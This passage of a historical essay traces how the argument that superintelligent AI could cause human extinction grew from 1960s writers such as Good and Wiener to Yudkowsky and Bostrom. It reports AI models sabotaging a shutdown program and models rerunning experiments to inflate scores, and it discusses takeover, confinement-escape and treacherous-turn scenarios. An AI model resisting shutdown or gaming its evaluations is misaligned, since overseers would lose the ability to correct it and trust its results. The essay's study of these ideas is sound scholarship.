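Other versions use a mathematical problem. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing equipment to do so. Bostrom used a similar example in 2002. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, who had not mentioned anyone dying in his 1966 article. In the best-known summary, from a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the machine neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms "which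 it can use for something else".

### Is indifference enough to kill everyone?

The pi machine is dangerous partly because its goal has no end. If its goal were only to calculate a thousand digits, it could finish almost at once and stop. Bostrom doubts that a limited goal is a reliable safeguard. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there were 32, using more and more resources to become slightly more certain. But it would do this only if it had no reason to save effort, so designers could prevent it by giving the machine such a reason.

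It is also unclear how much a machine would gain by killing everyone. The Earth catches less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could use the whole solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that a man with that fortune doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

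The example supports Yudkowsky only if the machine gives human survival no weight. A billionaire who cared even slightly about a stranger's life would pay $77 to save it. But a new machine would begin on Earth, where it would compete directly with people, who might switch it off or build a rival. It would have stronger reasons to remove them at the beginning than later, when it had the rest of the solar system.

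Bostrom also admits that other powerful agents complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands, since a machine with strong rivals may lose more by grabbing resources than it gains. He therefore concludes only that people can't assume a superintelligence with a harmless goal would leave them alone, not that it would kill them.

Still, the pi machine adds to the 1960s writing because it has an innocent goal and finds its own means of achieving it. Wiener's war machine could also destroy humanity without malice, but only after people had armed it and told it to win a war.

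| Premise | In the 1960s | Closest text of the time | What later writers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-improving machine will far surpass people | Present | Good's 1965 paper and Clarke's 1968 essay | It will improve itself even if nobody asks it to |
| A very intelligent machine can have almost any goal | Hinted at | Good's 1958 advice to give machines the aim of serving people | An argument that intelligence does not bring good goals with it |
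| People will probably give it the wrong goal | Present as a danger | Wiener's 1960 article | The mistake may not show until the machine is powerful |
| Almost any goal leads it to protect itself and gather resources | Hinted at | Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" and Good's 1970 machine that keeps people away from its switch | A general reason that applies even to a chess robot |
| It therefore has a reason to get rid of people | Missing | Wiener's war machine, which kills because people set it to fight | An indifferent machine with a harmless goal could do it |
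| People cannot confine or stop it | Present | Wiener on speed and Good on the power switch | Even a machine with almost no contact with the world might get out |

Good and Clarke did have part of Moravec's argument, but neither explained how people without a function would come to die.

### The claim since 2002

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among these risks. The definition is hard to apply to the 1960s texts, because intelligent machines would also originate on Earth. Clarke sometimes imagined people dying out while their machines flourished among the stars, and it is arguable whether that would be an existential catastrophe. The definition applies more clearly to Good's zombie world, where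 nobody is conscious.

The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, is a single sentence that calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention self-improvement or explain how extinction would happen. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

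In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that companies don't write goals into their AI systems. They train a system by adjusting its billions of numerical connections until it performs well, and can't tell by inspecting the result what it is trying to do. Wiener worried about badly worded orders, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about goals that nobody chose or wrote down. They predict human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's.

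The title is worded much more confidently than Bostrom's paper. If each of the six premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 per cent. For the conclusion to be 95 per cent likely by this route, each premise would need a probability above 99 per cent. People who think the conclusion is less likely than that may still want to act on it, since even 26 per cent is higher than the chance of major war that RAND's forecasters called intolerable in 1964.

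### Is it still speculation?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi objects that the whole argument is speculative. He writes that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement or a machine with strategic aims of its own. He considers the fear of extinction a distraction from job losses, bias and the concentration of power, which people can already measure. He also notes that AI models tend to flatter their users, and argues that this excessive deference is the opposite of the cold pursuit of goals that Bostrom's argument leads us to expect.

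El Louadi argues that sixty years without evidence should at least make people more sceptical, in answer to the usual reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He is right about people such as Good, who gave dates that have since passed. But the intelligence explosion is supposed to begin only when a machine becomes better than people at designing machines. If no such machine existed during those sixty years, believers and sceptics would both have expected no explosion, so its absence is poor evidence for either view.

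A similar answer applies to deference, because a weak machine with bad goals may cooperate until it becomes strong. But if obedience and rebellion both fit the theory, observing obedient machines can never count against it. Its defenders therefore need a prediction about machines that are not yet powerful. One such prediction is that they will try to protect themselves. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that some AI models sabotaged a program that was about to shut them down, so that they could finish a set of maths problems. The result shows that the behaviour can appear without malice, though OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the program much less often when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

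El Louadi's case against self-improvement quickly became dated. One of his charts compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. In the newer *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research. Each had to design experiments and interpret the results while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but the quality of the models' final results has kept doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn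 found no newly invented technique in 540 of the models' submissions or in the experts' submissions. They also chose the problems themselves, so they did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

Inventing a method is harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an Epoch AI test in which two models had to match a recent advance in AI training that they had never seen. With 3,000 hours of processor time each, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous count, and Claude Fable 5 made no improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, although they had noted in their records that this would inflate it. This is a small example of Wiener's gap between the goal given and the goal meant. Even so, Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast. OpenAI's *Research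 acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could finish alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent. El Louadi had written that every major design breakthrough of 2023 to 2025 came from people. According to the news site Infobae (2026), OpenAI's researchers still credited people with all the central ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For its successor two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

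## Did the later argument descend from the 1960s texts?

Showing that the later argument descends from the 1960s texts requires evidence that the people who made it read those texts, or read somebody who had. People can also work out an idea independently, decades after it first appeared in print. In 1879, for example, George Eliot wrote about machines that outlived humanity, but there is no sign that Good had read her.

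A resemblance between two arguments is weak evidence that one descended from the other, because people who think carefully about clever machines will notice some of the same things. Anyone might think of pulling out the plug, for example. Shared wording is better evidence, especially if it is odd, as few people would independently write about "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

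### From Good to Yudkowsky

Julius Lukasiewicz used exactly those words in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), so he had clearly read Good or someone who quoted him. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces the passage. Lukasiewicz added that the machine might "develop another form of life", and that a merely intelligent person was unlikely to predict what it would do. Vinge made the same point about prediction in 1993, but Lukasiewicz is not among his sources.

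Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's 1965 paper at length. It also credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells people to treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge could not find where Good had proposed the rule, even after asking for help online, but he clearly remembered hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. So at least one of Good's ideas had probably reached him decades before he wrote the paper.

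Vinge's other sources from the 1960s are mostly fiction. When he writes that recognition of "the cataclysm" spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, he cites a magazine piece he wrote in 1983 and three works of fiction, including his own story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) and Alfvén's satire. He does not cite Wiener or Clarke. Besides Good, the main non-fiction writer he cites from the decade is Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicted the end of progress. Vinge notes that Stent acknowledged that the development of more-than-human intelligence would upset this forecast.

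Marvin Minsky also connects the two periods. In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, he warned about designing programs to make themselves more and more powerful, because a small, careless design mistake could lead such a program to put its own goals ahead of ours. His examples included *The Monkey's Paw*, which Wiener had used in 1960, as well as *With Folded Hands* and *Colossus*. The afterword combines Wiener's concern about badly chosen goals with Good's idea of a self-improving machine, and Vinge almost certainly read it. *The Monkey's Paw* was famous, so Minsky need not have taken the example from Wiener, but both men had taught at MIT.

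Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vinge. He has said that he decided how to spend his life when he read a page of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). On that page, Vinge describes trying to extrapolate technology and finding himself at the edge of an abyss. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on Vinge's 1993 paper. Yudkowsky thought that another contributor had underestimated how different from people an artificial mind would be, and he began a long essay on designing one. By 2000 the essay had become his first full account of how to make a superintelligent machine friendly.

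Others read Good directly. Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline and ran the Singularity Institute from 2011, recalled reading Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion before he knew what "the Singularity" meant, and deciding that it changed everything. The philosopher David Chalmers credited the basic argument to Good's 1965 paper. There is therefore good evidence that the later argument's first premise, about machines that improve themselves, descends from Good, partly through Vinge.

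There is much less evidence that Good was the source of the argument that a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous. Omohundro based his version on von Neumann's economics. Good could have drawn on the same ideas in 1965, when he mentioned a "principle of rationality" that recommends maximising expected utility, as Omohundro's machines do. But he used it to explain how a machine might recognise words and other signals. He did not ask what a machine that maximised expected utility would do to anyone who got in its way.

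Good's own sources are harder to trace. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article based on Muehlhauser's work, pedrochaves suggests that Good built on von Neumann's lectures about complexity. The reference list of the 1965 paper does not support this. It has 112 entries, 29 of them by Good and none by von Neumann, Turing or Wiener. Good cites only three sources for the intelligence explosion, all of them his own earlier pieces.

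But a reference list doesn't show what people told each other. Good had talked about intelligent machines with Turing during the war, and in the 1958 lecture Good repeats something Wiener had told him about the origins of a theory of nerve cells. Good may have owed a great deal to both men without having anything in print to cite.

### What the quotations leave out

Good writes that the survival of man depends on the machine, that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it, and that the human race may become redundant. Only the condition about docility is in the famous paragraph, so a writer who quotes that paragraph alone leaves out the other two claims.

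Barrat complains that people almost always leave out both the opening line about survival and the condition about docility. Some well-known uses of the paper bear him out on the first but not on the second:

| Writer | Repeats the line about survival? | Repeats the condition about docility? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke (1968) | Yes, but about civilisation | No |
| Lukasiewicz (1974) | Yes, weakened to "may depend" | No, but he says the machine may take over |
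| Vinge (1993) | No | Yes |
| Muehlhauser (2012) | No | No |
| Barrat (2013) | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom (2014) | No | Yes |
| Burden (2023) | No | Yes |

The last of these, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), is a history of the field. Burden reads the condition as a hint that the machine could be dangerous.

Good wrote that people can stop inventing only if the machine cooperates. Without that condition, his sentence means that they will never have to invent anything again. Muehlhauser left the condition out of a history he published shortly before the timeline, although his institute existed to make such machines safe. He can't have meant to hide the danger, since he quoted Good's 1959 remark about the extermination of the human race just before the shortened passage. He probably wanted a short statement of the intelligence explosion, which comes before the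 condition in Good's text.

Conversely, a reader who sees the condition but not the opening line about survival may think Good was mainly worried about control, although he began the paper by urging people to build the machine soon.

The quotations also affected how later writers judged Good. Vinge wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". This criticism is fair to the 1965 paper, which spends only a few lines on those consequences, but unfair to Good's work as a whole. By then Good had written, in two texts that Vinge does not list among his sources, about the extermination of the human race and about a machine that replaces the people who guard its power switch.

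### The sentence that dropped out of sight

Good's remark that machines might bring about "the extermination of the human race" is on page 17 of his lecture that IBM printed in 1959 as a numbered research report, which far fewer people would see than a book or a journal article. Good cited the lecture in the famous paragraph, as one of three references just after the words "left far behind". Vinge omitted these references when he quoted the paragraph, as people usually do, so readers of the quotation would not see that Good had cited the lecture.

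Robert J. Bradbury prepared a web edition of the Good paper between September and November 1999. It includes the opening line and the full reference to the IBM report, so from late 1999 anyone with an internet connection could have read both, though they would still have needed to find a copy of the report.

The sentence was circulating again by 31 March 2012, when Muehlhauser quoted it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. That year, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also listed the lecture among earlier discussions of the intelligence explosion. It was still easy to miss, as pedrochaves's account shows. It says that nobody explicitly stated the risk from an intelligence explosion until Good did so in 1970, a date more than a decade too late.

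Barrat's account of Good's life does not mention the 1958 lecture either, and it dates Good's work on perceptrons for IBM to 1960. Missing the lecture helps to explain why Good's 1998 biographical note, which replaced "survival" with "extinction", struck Barrat as a complete reversal.

By 2012 Yudkowsky had been writing about dangerous superintelligence for more than a decade, and Omohundro had published his papers on AI drives. One of them may have seen the IBM report, but neither needed it. The report, the plainest early statement linking self-improving machines to human extinction, therefore probably had little or no influence on the later argument it resembles.

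### Histories that disagree

Muehlhauser writes that the ideas grew and changed over many decades as they passed from person to person, rather than appearing all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men". Burden also begins with old fears, in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the work of Butler and Asimov, and describes the modern problem of giving machines the right values as a refinement of them.

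The timeline is good evidence that the ideas existed early, but not that later writers got them from earlier ones. Muehlhauser arranged it by the date on which each idea first appeared, and "also see" beside an entry does not mean that the later writer had read the earlier one. His replies to readers suggest that he already held the views when he went looking for predecessors. When one reader, Wei Dai, doubted that the work had been worth his time, Muehlhauser answered that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that was new to him. He didn't find one. He also hoped the history would help people judge how often others reach such conclusions independently, and that judgment depends heavily on whether they had read each other.

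Another reader accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking because he had listed the people who saw the danger but not those who doubted it. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. One such critic was Arthur Samuel, who published a refutation of Wiener in Science in 1960. The timeline also omits Wiener, who came closer than anyone else in the decade to the modern worry about badly specified goals.

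In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that people could not take human extinction seriously until the Enlightenment, when they stopped assuming that the universe would always contain minds like ours. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), dates the current outlook to around the turn of the twenty-first century, decades after the 1960s texts. In this outlook, new technologies such as AI make the future look more dangerous than the past. On Torres's account, a sentence in a research report may state an idea for the first time without making it a subject that people study.

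Good proposed an association in 1970, but by Muehlhauser's reckoning nobody founded anything suitable until the Extropy Institute in 1991 or the Singularity Institute in 2000. That gap supports the view that the later argument did not descend from the 1960s texts. Burden likewise describes a "paradigm shift" in the 2000s, when writers began to reason about AI systems with decision theory and probability instead of speculating. But Burden's account also fits the opposing view, because it treats the fears as old and only the discipline as new. Bostrom rightly complained in *Superintelligence* that most of the field's pioneers had given the risk no serious thought, though Minsky had at least raised the question of control in 1966.

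Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new technology, puts Wiener at the centre of the story and calls him the original AI doomer. People who see a recurring panic use much the same evidence as people who see a gradual accumulation, but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that if people have feared machines since Butler and the machines have not yet destroyed humanity, the latest fear may be no better founded than the earlier ones.

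Butler, Wiener and Good warned of different dangers. Butler described human servitude to machines, Wiener a machine that follows a bad rule too quickly for anyone to correct it, and Good a machine that designs its successors. Good's argument is therefore no more credible because Butler's satire came first, and no less credible because machines have not enslaved anyone since 1863.

Some critics look for the argument's origin in ideology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres argued in 2024 that the race to build human-level AI grew out of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose roots they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. The 1960s texts offer some support for this view. In 1962 Good thought that specially bred geniuses might have to produce the explosion if machines could not, and in 1968 Clarke joked about machines killing everyone with an IQ below 150. But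 Wiener does not fit this tradition, since he mocked people who admired machines and who found human beings unreliable.

A milder version of the charge is that belief in the singularity resembles religion. Burden reports that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil on or beyond the "visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, the sudden removal of the faithful from the Earth. The resemblance may explain why the idea attracts some people, but it can't show that the idea is false, because people can believe a true thing for bad reasons.

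### What counts as "the idea"

Much of the disagreement over where the singularity began comes from different definitions of the term. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the 1965 paper with a concept "later known as" the singularity. Burden credits von Neumann with the first use of the word, though the only evidence is a conversation that Ulam recalled. Vinge quoted the same recollection but noted that von Neumann did not seem to be thinking of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. The concept therefore began with von Neumann if it means very fast progress, and with Good if it means machines that design better machines.

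Muehlhauser left Turing's 1950 paper out of the timeline because it was only about whether AI was possible. But in the same year, he and Salamon cited it, along with von Neumann's work on self-reproduction and all four of Good's main discussions, in a single list of people who had considered how likely an intelligence explosion was and what it would lead to. A reader of that list could easily assume that they had all made the same argument.

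Later vocabulary can also make an old text look more advanced than it is. The best-known case in *AI Risk & Opportunity* is calling Butler's prediction an "existential risk", but the entry for Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is a stronger one. In the novel, a program spreads from computer to computer, makes itself more intelligent, and fakes its own death so that it can gain power in secret. Muehlhauser says that the program develops "convergent instrumental subgoals" and carries out a "treacherous turn". Bostrom introduced the term "treacherous turn" in a book published after Muehlhauser wrote.

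The comparison is reasonable, because Ryan's program protects itself, gathers resources and deceives people. But Ryan showed only one program behaving this way in a story. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that programs with almost any goal would have reason to do so, which a plot can't establish. Muehlhauser blurs this difference when he describes the plot of *Colossus* and then says that Cade "argued the same thing" in the same year. Cade gave reasons why governments would hand over power, which readers can test, while Jones only had to make the handover believable in a novel.

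Fiction still belongs in the history of influence, because a story may be the best evidence of where a writer first met an idea, even if it is poor evidence that the events it describes will happen. Vinge cites more stories than scientific papers in describing how the idea spread, and Yudkowsky traced his conviction to a volume of science fiction.

### Where the missing evidence might be

The most useful records would be the early messages of the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Its members discussed AI, life extension and other ways of changing the human condition, and both Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to it in the 1990s. Muehlhauser wrote that the messages from before 1998 were private by agreement, and that publishing them would require permission from everyone involved, which he thought nearly impossible to get. Wei Dai then pointed out that the public archive already contained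 messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. The messages from the first five years, when Vinge's paper was published, would still be private.

If somebody on the list quoted Good's 1970 paper in those years, his story about the power switch may have shaped later arguments that nobody could confine a superintelligence. If nobody did, independent discovery becomes more likely. Good's machine and Vinge's prisoner both gain their freedom by giving advice, but the method is obvious enough that two people could have thought of it separately.

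A search for citations of the IBM report between 1965 and 2012 would show whether the "extermination" sentence really went unnoticed in those years. Early drafts by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro would show whether they read Good before or after working out their own arguments, which published reference lists can't show. Good's letters might reveal what he took from Turing and Wiener, and perhaps where Vinge heard about the Meta-Golden Rule.
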